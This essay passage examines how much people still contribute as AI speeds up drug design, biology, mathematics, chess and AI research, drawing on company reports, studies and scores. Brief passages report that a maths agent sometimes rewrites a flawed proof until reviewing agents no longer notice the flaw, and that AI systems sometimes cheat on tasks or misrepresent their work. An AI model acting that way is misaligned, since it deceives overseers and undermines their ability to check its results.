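Even leaving that cell in the table empty is generous, because chemists have to make and test molecules while they refine them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up an early part of this work. Claude designed small proteins that attach to chosen target proteins, which is how many medicines work. Specialists have needed weeks or months for each target. Claude had 24 to 48 hours, and its designs succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, though all 90 of its designs for one bacterial protein failed. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks. Anthropic concedes that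 a protein that binds tightly is only the first step towards a drug, and that many delays in drug development stem more from policy and operations than from science.

Intelligence might help more by choosing better drugs than by designing them faster. By Paul and colleagues' figures, 54 per cent of drugs pass Phase I, 34 per cent of those pass Phase II, 70 per cent of the remainder pass Phase III, and regulators approve 91 per cent of what is left. Only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter trials therefore reach patients. If machines could pick only drugs that would succeed, the same number of trials would produce more than eight times as many medicines, but the first would still take nine years to arrive. People who are ill now would therefore benefit little from the compressed century, though people who fall ill fifteen years from now might benefit a lot.

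Trials can also go much faster than usual. Moderna says it settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the US regulator authorised emergency use on 18 December. Authorisation came 342 days after the sequence was published, so instant design would have saved less than one per cent of the time. Moderna saved years because the stages of testing overlapped, governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the virus was so common that a trial with 30,000 volunteers soon had enough infections to judge the vaccine.

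Amodei cites the Covid vaccines as evidence that trials of very effective treatments can be short. That seems right for a vaccine against a common infection. A short trial would be harder for a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later, unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the disease, and they would probably need years of patient data to show that it did. The vaccine case also illustrates a danger that Chan and colleagues describe. AI could speed up the design of viruses as well as vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture and administer each dose of a vaccine.

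Some delays come from waiting for someone to be available rather than from physical limits or the difficulty of the work. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a laboratory's routine check of a chemical, and Claude produced an analysis and written report within 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. The laboratory recorded about two minutes of hands-on work for a measurement of this kind, so most of the four days must have been spent on other steps and on waiting. An AI system would save time here by being available, even if it was no better at chemistry than the staff.

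### An enzyme system with more than one discoverer

Deutsch believes that people can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, and that an AI could outdo them only in speed and memory, which people could also improve with technology. If he is right, people would always be able to take part in science, but it wouldn't follow that machines need human collaborators.

Two cases from 2026 suggest what people still contribute. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, whose function is unknown, occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

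*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, considered 3,564 candidates and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

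The discovery built on earlier human work. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces the system to a viral genome that Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two colleagues published in 2021, from a virus found on American pig farms. They had identified the enzyme but had not described the repeats or the partner gene.

People also did the work that followed. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's scientists first reused another team's 2022 data on a viral infection and found that the repeats produced many small RNAs. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it does anything with these RNAs. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that human scientists do all the programme's laboratory work.

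Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that the discovery was independent. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he thinks the finding matches its work. He told TRT Haber, in *Anthropic'in Claude'u virüslerin genetik kodu ile çalışmaya başladı*, that this was the same finding, not just two groups studying related proteins.

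If Claude drew on the Copenhagen drafts, Mestre's group contributed to the discovery and the agents were less independent than Anthropic claims. If it didn't, people had already found the system without Anthropic's search, and science would probably have had the result once they published. The search would then have added only an earlier date and some laboratory evidence. Either way, the case is weaker evidence of what machines can add than the announcement suggested.

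The evidence doesn't settle whether the agent made a fresh discovery or was guided by something in its training. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the Anthropic preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, relies on session transcripts in which the agent finds the repeats by examining the DNA directly. It also links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This favours a fresh discovery, but a transcript can't show whether the model's training led it to look closely at that enzyme. Anthropic could help settle this by letting outsiders check whether the Copenhagen drafts were in the model's training data.

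Later tests showed that the discovery was also partly luck. According to Infobae, Anthropic ran the same search ten more times with the same instructions, and none of those runs found the repeats. This is slight evidence against Claude having memorised the answer, since a memorised answer should have come up more than once in eleven attempts. It also means that a company might have to search many times for each discovery. If every run took 21.5 hours, eleven in a row would take about ten days, which is still quick compared with the weeks to months that Anthropic estimates an experienced scientist would need for the same analysis.

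The models' success depended heavily on how people presented the data. Anthropic asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same sequences. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable spotted the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32 per cent. In 39 per cent of its attempts with files, that model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat. People therefore contributed by knowing how to set up the problem, though an AI system could probably learn to do this.

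Outside scientists have been interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing at MIT, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told TRT Haber that the results were preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. Whether the discovery matters won't be clear until someone works out what the system does. For now, that requires people to do the lab work at Anthropic, though robots might eventually take over.

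### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so machines can go further in it without people. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by a model it has not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) highlights a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

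People supplied the questions in both examples. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859, and W. V. D. Hodge proposed his conjecture in the mid-twentieth century. Many of the manuscripts also come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that people designed so that a computer could check every step of an argument. But people have already made these contributions, and a machine can use Riemann's question and the Lean software without further help. Its reliance on earlier mathematicians therefore doesn't show that it needs living ones.

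Checking is the more obvious job for people now. A mathematician reading one manuscript a week would need nearly fourteen years to read them all. The Lean proofs greatly reduce this work because the computer checks the steps, but she still has to examine what has been proved. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number above 10 and below 5 is prime, since no such number exists, and a subtler mistake in a definition could make an important-looking theorem just as empty.

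The manuscripts without Lean proofs need much closer reading, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. Specialists have had only days to look at them, so it is too early to say how many are correct, let alone interesting.

People may still argue about who deserves credit for a correct proof. TRT Haber compares Mestre's complaint with claims that mathematicians made after OpenAI announced it had solved a well-known problem. Lean can't help with such disputes, because checking every step of a proof doesn't show where the idea came from.

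The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this. By that standard, 722 correct proofs that nobody had read would be very little progress. People would always be necessary, but in the way that an audience is necessary to a concert. A mathematician who studied and understood one of the proofs would benefit from it, but she would contribute only if she then saw something in it that the machines had missed.

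## When a person improves on a machine's work

A mathematician who notices something the machines missed improves the result, so she is a contributor. To do this regularly, she needs knowledge that the machines lack, and she has to recognise when to overrule them. A person may know that a machine makes mistakes and still make its work worse, because she can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

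### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose a machine reads medical scans and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor checks every answer. She corrects 20 per cent of its errors (2 cases) but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its right answers (4.5 cases on average). Together they get 87.5 right, so the patients would be better off if she left the machine's answers unchanged.

More generally, let p be the share of cases that the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. The pair's score is

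p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

which is higher than p only if w is less than c(1 − p)/p. The table shows the same doctor working with better and better machines.

| Machine alone | Machine and doctor | Rate of wrong overrules at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 13.3% |
| 80 | 80 | 5% |
| 90 | 87.5 | 2.2% |
| 99 | 94.25 | 0.2% |
| 99.9 | 94.9 | 0.02% |

She improves on the first machine's results, makes no difference to the second's and makes the others' worse, though her skill stays the same. The machine that scores 99% makes ten errors in a thousand cases. She fixes two of them, so she improves the results only if she spoils fewer than two of the 990 right answers. Even if she fixed all ten, she could spoil at most nine and still improve the results.

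Keeping c at 20 per cent probably overstates how well she would do. As machines improve, they are likely to stop making obvious errors first, and the errors that remain will be harder for her to spot.

A person would do better to overrule the machine only where she has a good reason. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients take a drug that isn't in their records. The machine gets 6 of those 20 cases wrong and 4 of the other 980, so it is right 99 per cent of the time. A nurse who has asked the patients what they take decides only those 20 cases, and gets 19 right. This leaves 5 errors instead of 10, even though the nurse might do far worse than the machine on the other patients. But if someone adds the drug to the records, the machine can use that information too, and her advantage may disappear.

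### Chess teams

Chess has one of the longest records of people and machines working together. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) recalls a match he played in León, Spain, in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue as world champion. He and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could each consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers they drew 3–3, because the machines checked both players' tactics and removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

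In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat the strongest computers playing alone. Even Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov credits their skill at getting the computers to look very deeply into positions. They understood chess less well than the grandmasters, so they seem to have contributed mainly by knowing when a computer's first answer needed checking.

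Later analysis makes the teams' superiority look less clear. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with computers playing alone in the same years. He judged the play with a stronger engine (a program that chooses chess moves) from 2013. The teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched this engine's choices. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places, mostly because of one series of engine matches that allowed more thinking time than the freestyle games.

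Any advantage shrank as engines improved. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, observed that humans could contribute less and less, and that the famous tournament took place two years before Rybka, a much stronger engine, came to dominate computer chess. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) describes a forum discussion among Rybka users, some of whom thought that people no longer improved on engines at ninety minutes a game, although the best teams had done so around 2008. They thought people still helped if each move could take a day. These were opinions, not results of a controlled test, but the difference between fast and slow games makes sense, because a person needs time to notice that two engines disagree and to have them search further. Someone who hurries may add more mistakes than she removes.

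People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes his 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion. On his twelfth move he made a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece, and engines still rejected it after days of analysis. The move prepared a bishop sacrifice four moves later, and the engines evaluated the sacrifice as winning only after he had them analyze the position that followed it. Edwards had written a book about that kind of sacrifice, so he met both parts of the condition: he knew something the engines had missed, and he knew where to distrust them.

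Such chances soon became rare. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* records that 119 of the 136 games in the world championship final of 2020 to 2022 were draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, and 116 of the 120 games that didn't involve him were draws. Edwards won two games and took the title on a tie-break. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he admits that one of those wins came from a clerical error. He thinks engines based on neural networks have changed everything, and reports that strong tournaments now regularly end without a win.

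Edwards still insists that nobody could compete at this level just by playing an engine's first choice. The draws are consistent with this, because two equally good teams would mostly draw even if both would play worse without their humans. But so many draws leave very little for a person to gain. Edwards also says that Russian players finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad primarily because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers. If he is right, access to powerful computers now matters more than the differences between experienced players.

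Engines alone therefore seem to have caught up with teams at ninety minutes a game by about 2013, eight years after the freestyle tournament. When players had days for each move, they could still find winning ideas in 2017 but had little left to find by 2022. People also used to decide which program to trust when two of them disagreed, but a program now makes this choice, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

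*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) paraphrases the writer Gwern, who sees no chance of any useful combination of person and machine lasting more than ten years, because the human will soon be only a liability. A reader objected that chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, so it may be a poor guide to other work. Gwern answered that, in that case, people should not have used chess teams to promise a future of partnership either. Both points seem fair. Chess shows that a partnership need not last just because people and machines have different strengths, but it can't show how long partnerships will last in medicine or law, where people often have private information like the nurse's.

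### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

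On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The averages hide large differences:

| Comparison with the better of person or AI alone | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
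| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final one.

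The last two rows fit the arithmetic of overruling. In one experiment, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, people lose the ability to supervise a machine at about the time it becomes better than they are at the task.

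Part of the average loss may come from the method. If a person and an AI are about equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the comparison uses that lucky score as its standard. But this can't easily explain a loss as large as 0.54.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, a somewhat larger loss than in the older experiments. The remaining results, more than nine-tenths of the total, can't show whether the person was needed.

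Pairs did better when they divided the work, as the nurse in the example did, though those studies may also have differed in other ways. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes time, so many of them probably tested models that companies have since replaced. Better models would score higher on their own, so they would be harder for a pair to beat.

A person working with a machine can do much worse than the machine alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written case histories. Doctors with GPT-4, now an old model, and their usual reference works had a median score of 76 per cent, and doctors with only the reference works had 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. The doctors with GPT-4 presumably gained so little because they ignored much of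 its good advice. But somebody had already questioned and examined the patients and written down what mattered, so the trial left out the part of the job in which a doctor is most likely to have information that the machine lacks.

### Filling a gap in a proof

Mathematicians have used much newer systems for their own research. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which one AI agent discusses a problem with a mathematician and then divides the work among other agents. Some search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, while others review the results. The mathematician can read the work in progress and intervene at any time.

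Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, gave the system a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. A group is an algebraic structure that mathematicians can describe by listing some generating elements and the relations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system tried to prove and disprove this at the same time. It soon produced a proof, but one of its reviewing agents found a flaw in it.

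Lackenby read the rejected proof and thought its strategy was very clever. When he read the reviewer's criticism, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He then generalised the result and added examples. In a final review, the system found two minor mistakes, which he fixed.

Lackenby made a real contribution, and it meets the condition exactly. He knew an argument that the system hadn't found, and he recognised that the system was wrong to treat the attempt as a failure. The reviewing agent helped by showing him where to look. He thinks the system works best when its user knows the subject. But nobody reports running it again without him, so it is unclear whether another attempt would have filled the gap or a stronger model would have filled it at once.

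The machine can improve on the person's work too. Another user, Gergely Bérczi, gave the system conjectures about the coefficients in a certain expansion, with notes on the background and on methods to try. An agent found that one conjecture failed in the two smallest cases, and a second agent proposed a proof for the rest. People were still checking that proof when the paper came out. A third user, Semon Rezchikov, said the system had shown him that an approach he could easily have spent a week on was a dead end.

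Zheng and colleagues chose these cases to show what the system can do, and they say that other users found it less effective. They also report that an agent that can't repair a flawed proof sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer notice the flaw. This is fairly rare, but the resulting errors can be hard for people to find too, which makes it harder to overrule the system. An expert also needs days to verify a twenty-page proof that the system can draft in minutes.

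### From 48 per cent to 97.6 in four months

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, give some idea of how quickly the room for such corrections can shrink. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of the problem writers, reports that AI solved about 2 per cent of the problems at first and that the organisers expected scores to stay below 5 per cent for years. Within months scores were between 10 and 25 per cent, so Epoch asked mathematicians for a harder set, Tier 4, of problems they might work on themselves or give to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. Epoch thought AI might take decades to solve some of them.

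In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that the AI co-mathematician had solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48 per cent, a record at the time. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of Tier 4 and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

No mathematician helped the Google system with the test, so the result doesn't show a machine alone overtaking a human-machine team. The system's developers had switched off its opening discussion and its requests for help. Epoch's staff typed in each problem, and the system had up to 48 hours to give a single final answer. FrontierMath tests normally work in a similar way, with the model receiving a question and tools for running code, so Astra presumably had no help with its answers either. In both cases, people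 had written the problems and the answers used for marking.

The two scores therefore compare two machines. A mathematician working with the Google system might have solved many more than 23 problems, but Zheng and colleagues report no such score. The corrections also make the improvement look larger or smaller than it was, depending on which problems contained mistakes. The Google system also used more computing than most of its competitors.

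The scores do show how much room was left for a person to improve on the systems' answers. A mathematician who corrected a fifth of a system's wrong answers without spoiling any right ones would have added about ten points to the Google system's score in May, but only about half a point to Astra's in September. If she had also spoiled some right answers, she would have lowered the score overall by spoiling more than 22 per cent of them in May, or more than half of one per cent in September.

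On self-contained problems with a single checkable answer, most of the opportunity to correct the best machine therefore disappeared in four months, compared with about eight years for the freestyle chess teams. Research problems are less neatly defined. Lackenby had no answer key, and after the original problem was solved, he improved the result by finding a more general version of it. A test with fixed questions can't measure this kind of contribution.

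### Choosing the question and judging the answer

Many mathematicians would say that solving problems was never the most important part of their work. Zheng and colleagues quote Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, who valued the art of posing a question above solving it. They think AI reviewers can catch slips and missing references but currently lack the intuition to judge whether a result is deep or significant. Lackenby saw no point in having the system solve a problem he had no idea about.

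People can still contribute a lot to a machine's work while doing only a small part of it. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extract the results. The researchers chose the question, set the rules for including studies and checked 30 papers at each stage. Their rules excluded every study that hadn't been peer reviewed, and a different choice might have changed the result.

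But this doesn't show that the work will always need them. Lackenby took his problem from a published list, and a program could have typed in the next one. Predicting which unsolved problem will open up a new field is harder, but such predictions can be right or wrong. If machines became better at making them, a person who kept overriding the machines' choices would make the research worse, as the doctor did with the scans. The same applies to judging significance, if that means predicting what other mathematicians will find useful.

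Some choices are about which goal to pursue rather than what will happen. Suppose the families of children with a rare disease want research into that disease, while a machine calculates that the same effort would save more lives elsewhere. The machine may be right about the number of lives, and it may be better than the families at choosing which experiments to run. But it can't correct them about what they want, and they can want it without being better than the machine at anything. They act as decision-makers when they choose the goal, which they can do only if they have some authority over what the machine works on.

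## What people still do in AI research

The people who choose the goals of AI research mostly work at a handful of companies, which have begun to publish figures on how much of the rest of the research they leave to machines. These figures matter for the feedback loop because any work that still needs people can slow the loop down.

### An index of who leads

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that go into building a frontier model, from deciding what to work on to writing up the results. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it.

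| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of it and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
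| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. Chan and colleagues give the starting figure as 1 per cent in March. They also describe the 26 per cent as work that AI completed autonomously under high-level supervision, which is a little too strong because at level 4 a person still corrects the AI's course and approves its output.

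Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages, and AI systems did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters most, since at least 64 per cent of Anthropic's work is at level 3. If a generous rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the index would rise by more than six points. But generous rating can't explain most of the increase since February unless the rater became far more generous in six months.

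The share can also rise without machines taking over anything that people used to do. If people do 100 units of work and AI systems lead another 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, the machines lead 26 per cent of the total, while people still do their original 100. At least some of Claude's work is of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it.

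Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that an average can also hide projects in which AI leads every task. An index of 26 per cent might mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that it leads every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. In the second case, some feedback loops would already be running with people only supervising them. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, want companies to report the level for each kind of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads everything.

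### Code, agents and the research intern

Machines have taken over programming more completely than any other part of the work. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By November the figure was above 90 per cent, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Chan and colleagues quote a vaguer report from Google that almost all its work on code involves AI, which could mean level 1 or any level above it.

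Such percentages are a poor guide to how much people still do. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to add 100 lines a day would now add 800, and up to 160 of them would not be Claude's, which is more than her entire output in 2024. But some of those 160 may come from other automatic tools or be counted as not Claude's because of gaps in the company's records, so she may write almost nothing by hand. One employee had written no code for about five months. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

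OpenAI measures its progress by the size of the tasks its agents can do. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning an AI system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. These ratios show how heavily people use agents, but an agent can spend a day on something a good researcher would have known not to try.

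The agents also often need help. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the agents completed successfully. This figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. It also doesn't measure how much help people gave, since one intervention could be a brief hint or a complete change of approach.

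Anthropic's results look better than OpenAI's. On its most open-ended programming tasks, 76 per cent of Claude's sessions in May succeeded without correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' results may still be compatible, because OpenAI sorted tasks by length rather than by how open-ended they were, and combined several months in which its agents were improving. A researcher might also intervene because she has changed her mind, rather than because the agent has failed. Both companies used AI to classify the sessions.

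All these figures are self-reported, and METR has been sceptical of such evidence before. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little information about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR then spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, it concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

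This is much better evidence than a company's survey of its own staff, although it doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. The published assessment also leaves out most of the decisive evidence, as Pistillo and colleagues complain, so readers have to take much of it on trust. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees' (Shirin Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). If those evaluators can publish what they find, readers will have less need to rely on the company's word.

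### When somebody else has set the goal

Machines do best when people have already decided what counts as success. Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

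The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real training. METR (2026) worries more broadly that an agent in this kind of test might solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve a leading company's methods, where experts have already removed most of the waste.

Another experiment gave the agents much more freedom. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that matters because people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by

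(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would score one half.

Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent after roughly a week. The agents scored 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people normally work about 80 hours a week between them, so the agents spent about ten times as long on the problem. Nobody knows what the researchers would have scored after ten weeks, but that may not matter to a company that can buy the agents' work at this price.

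People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as their only meaningful role. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells, which suggests that a high score didn't quite mean the problem was solved. Somebody had to test the method on larger models to find that out. An agent that optimises a score has no reason to look for faults in the score unless its instructions tell it to.

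### The next step in a real project

Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose what to do next. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on course. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

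Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, so these results do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. This lower win rate also makes it less likely that the judge simply preferred proposals from other copies of Claude.

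The two results allow a rough estimate of how bad researchers would have to be before the model's choices were better overall. Suppose every moment is of one kind or the other, and q is the share at which the researcher is about to take a detour. If Mythos Preview wins 64 per cent of the time at those moments and 20 per cent at the rest, it wins

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all comparisons. This is more than half only if q is above 0.68, so researchers would have to be going wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions.

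Counting wins doesn't measure how much time each choice wastes. A detour might waste three days, while a slightly inferior step might waste ten minutes, so a researcher could benefit from seeing the model's suggestions even if most of them were worse than her own. But she would have to recognise the good ones, which the doctor failed to do with the scans. Anthropic identified the detours by looking at how the sessions turned out, which the researcher can't do while she is deciding.

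The improvement may matter more than the score itself. Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher than the model that had been Anthropic's best five months earlier. But the 64 per cent figure is based on only 129 moments, so it could be off by about eight points either way by chance.

### What takes skill and what takes authority

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. According to its figures on interventions, people also step in when agents get stuck.

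People are needed to repair training runs only as long as they do it better than machines, and machines are improving quickly. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

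People may also lose this skill by not using it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Someone in that position still has to fix failures but is becoming less able to.

Judging results also mostly takes skill, because whether an experiment supports a conclusion doesn't depend on who is in charge. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, says that a system leading its own research would have to validate its results, reject weak directions and account for where its findings came from. The survey says current systems are far from meeting that standard. According to Chan and colleagues, these systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have reason to check how the work was done as well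 as its conclusions.

Machines can help with the checking. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through. Whether the reviewer is better than people overall also depends on how many sound changes it would have rejected.

Choosing research questions takes both skill and authority. The skill lies in predicting, for example, which experiment is most likely to make a model better at mathematics. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems already predict better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work. But a company's leaders decide, based on what they want, whether to use its chips on mathematics at all, rather than on safety or cheaper models. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal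 share of its agents' output, measured in tokens. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because an agent could write a decision that commits a thousand chips for a month in one sentence.

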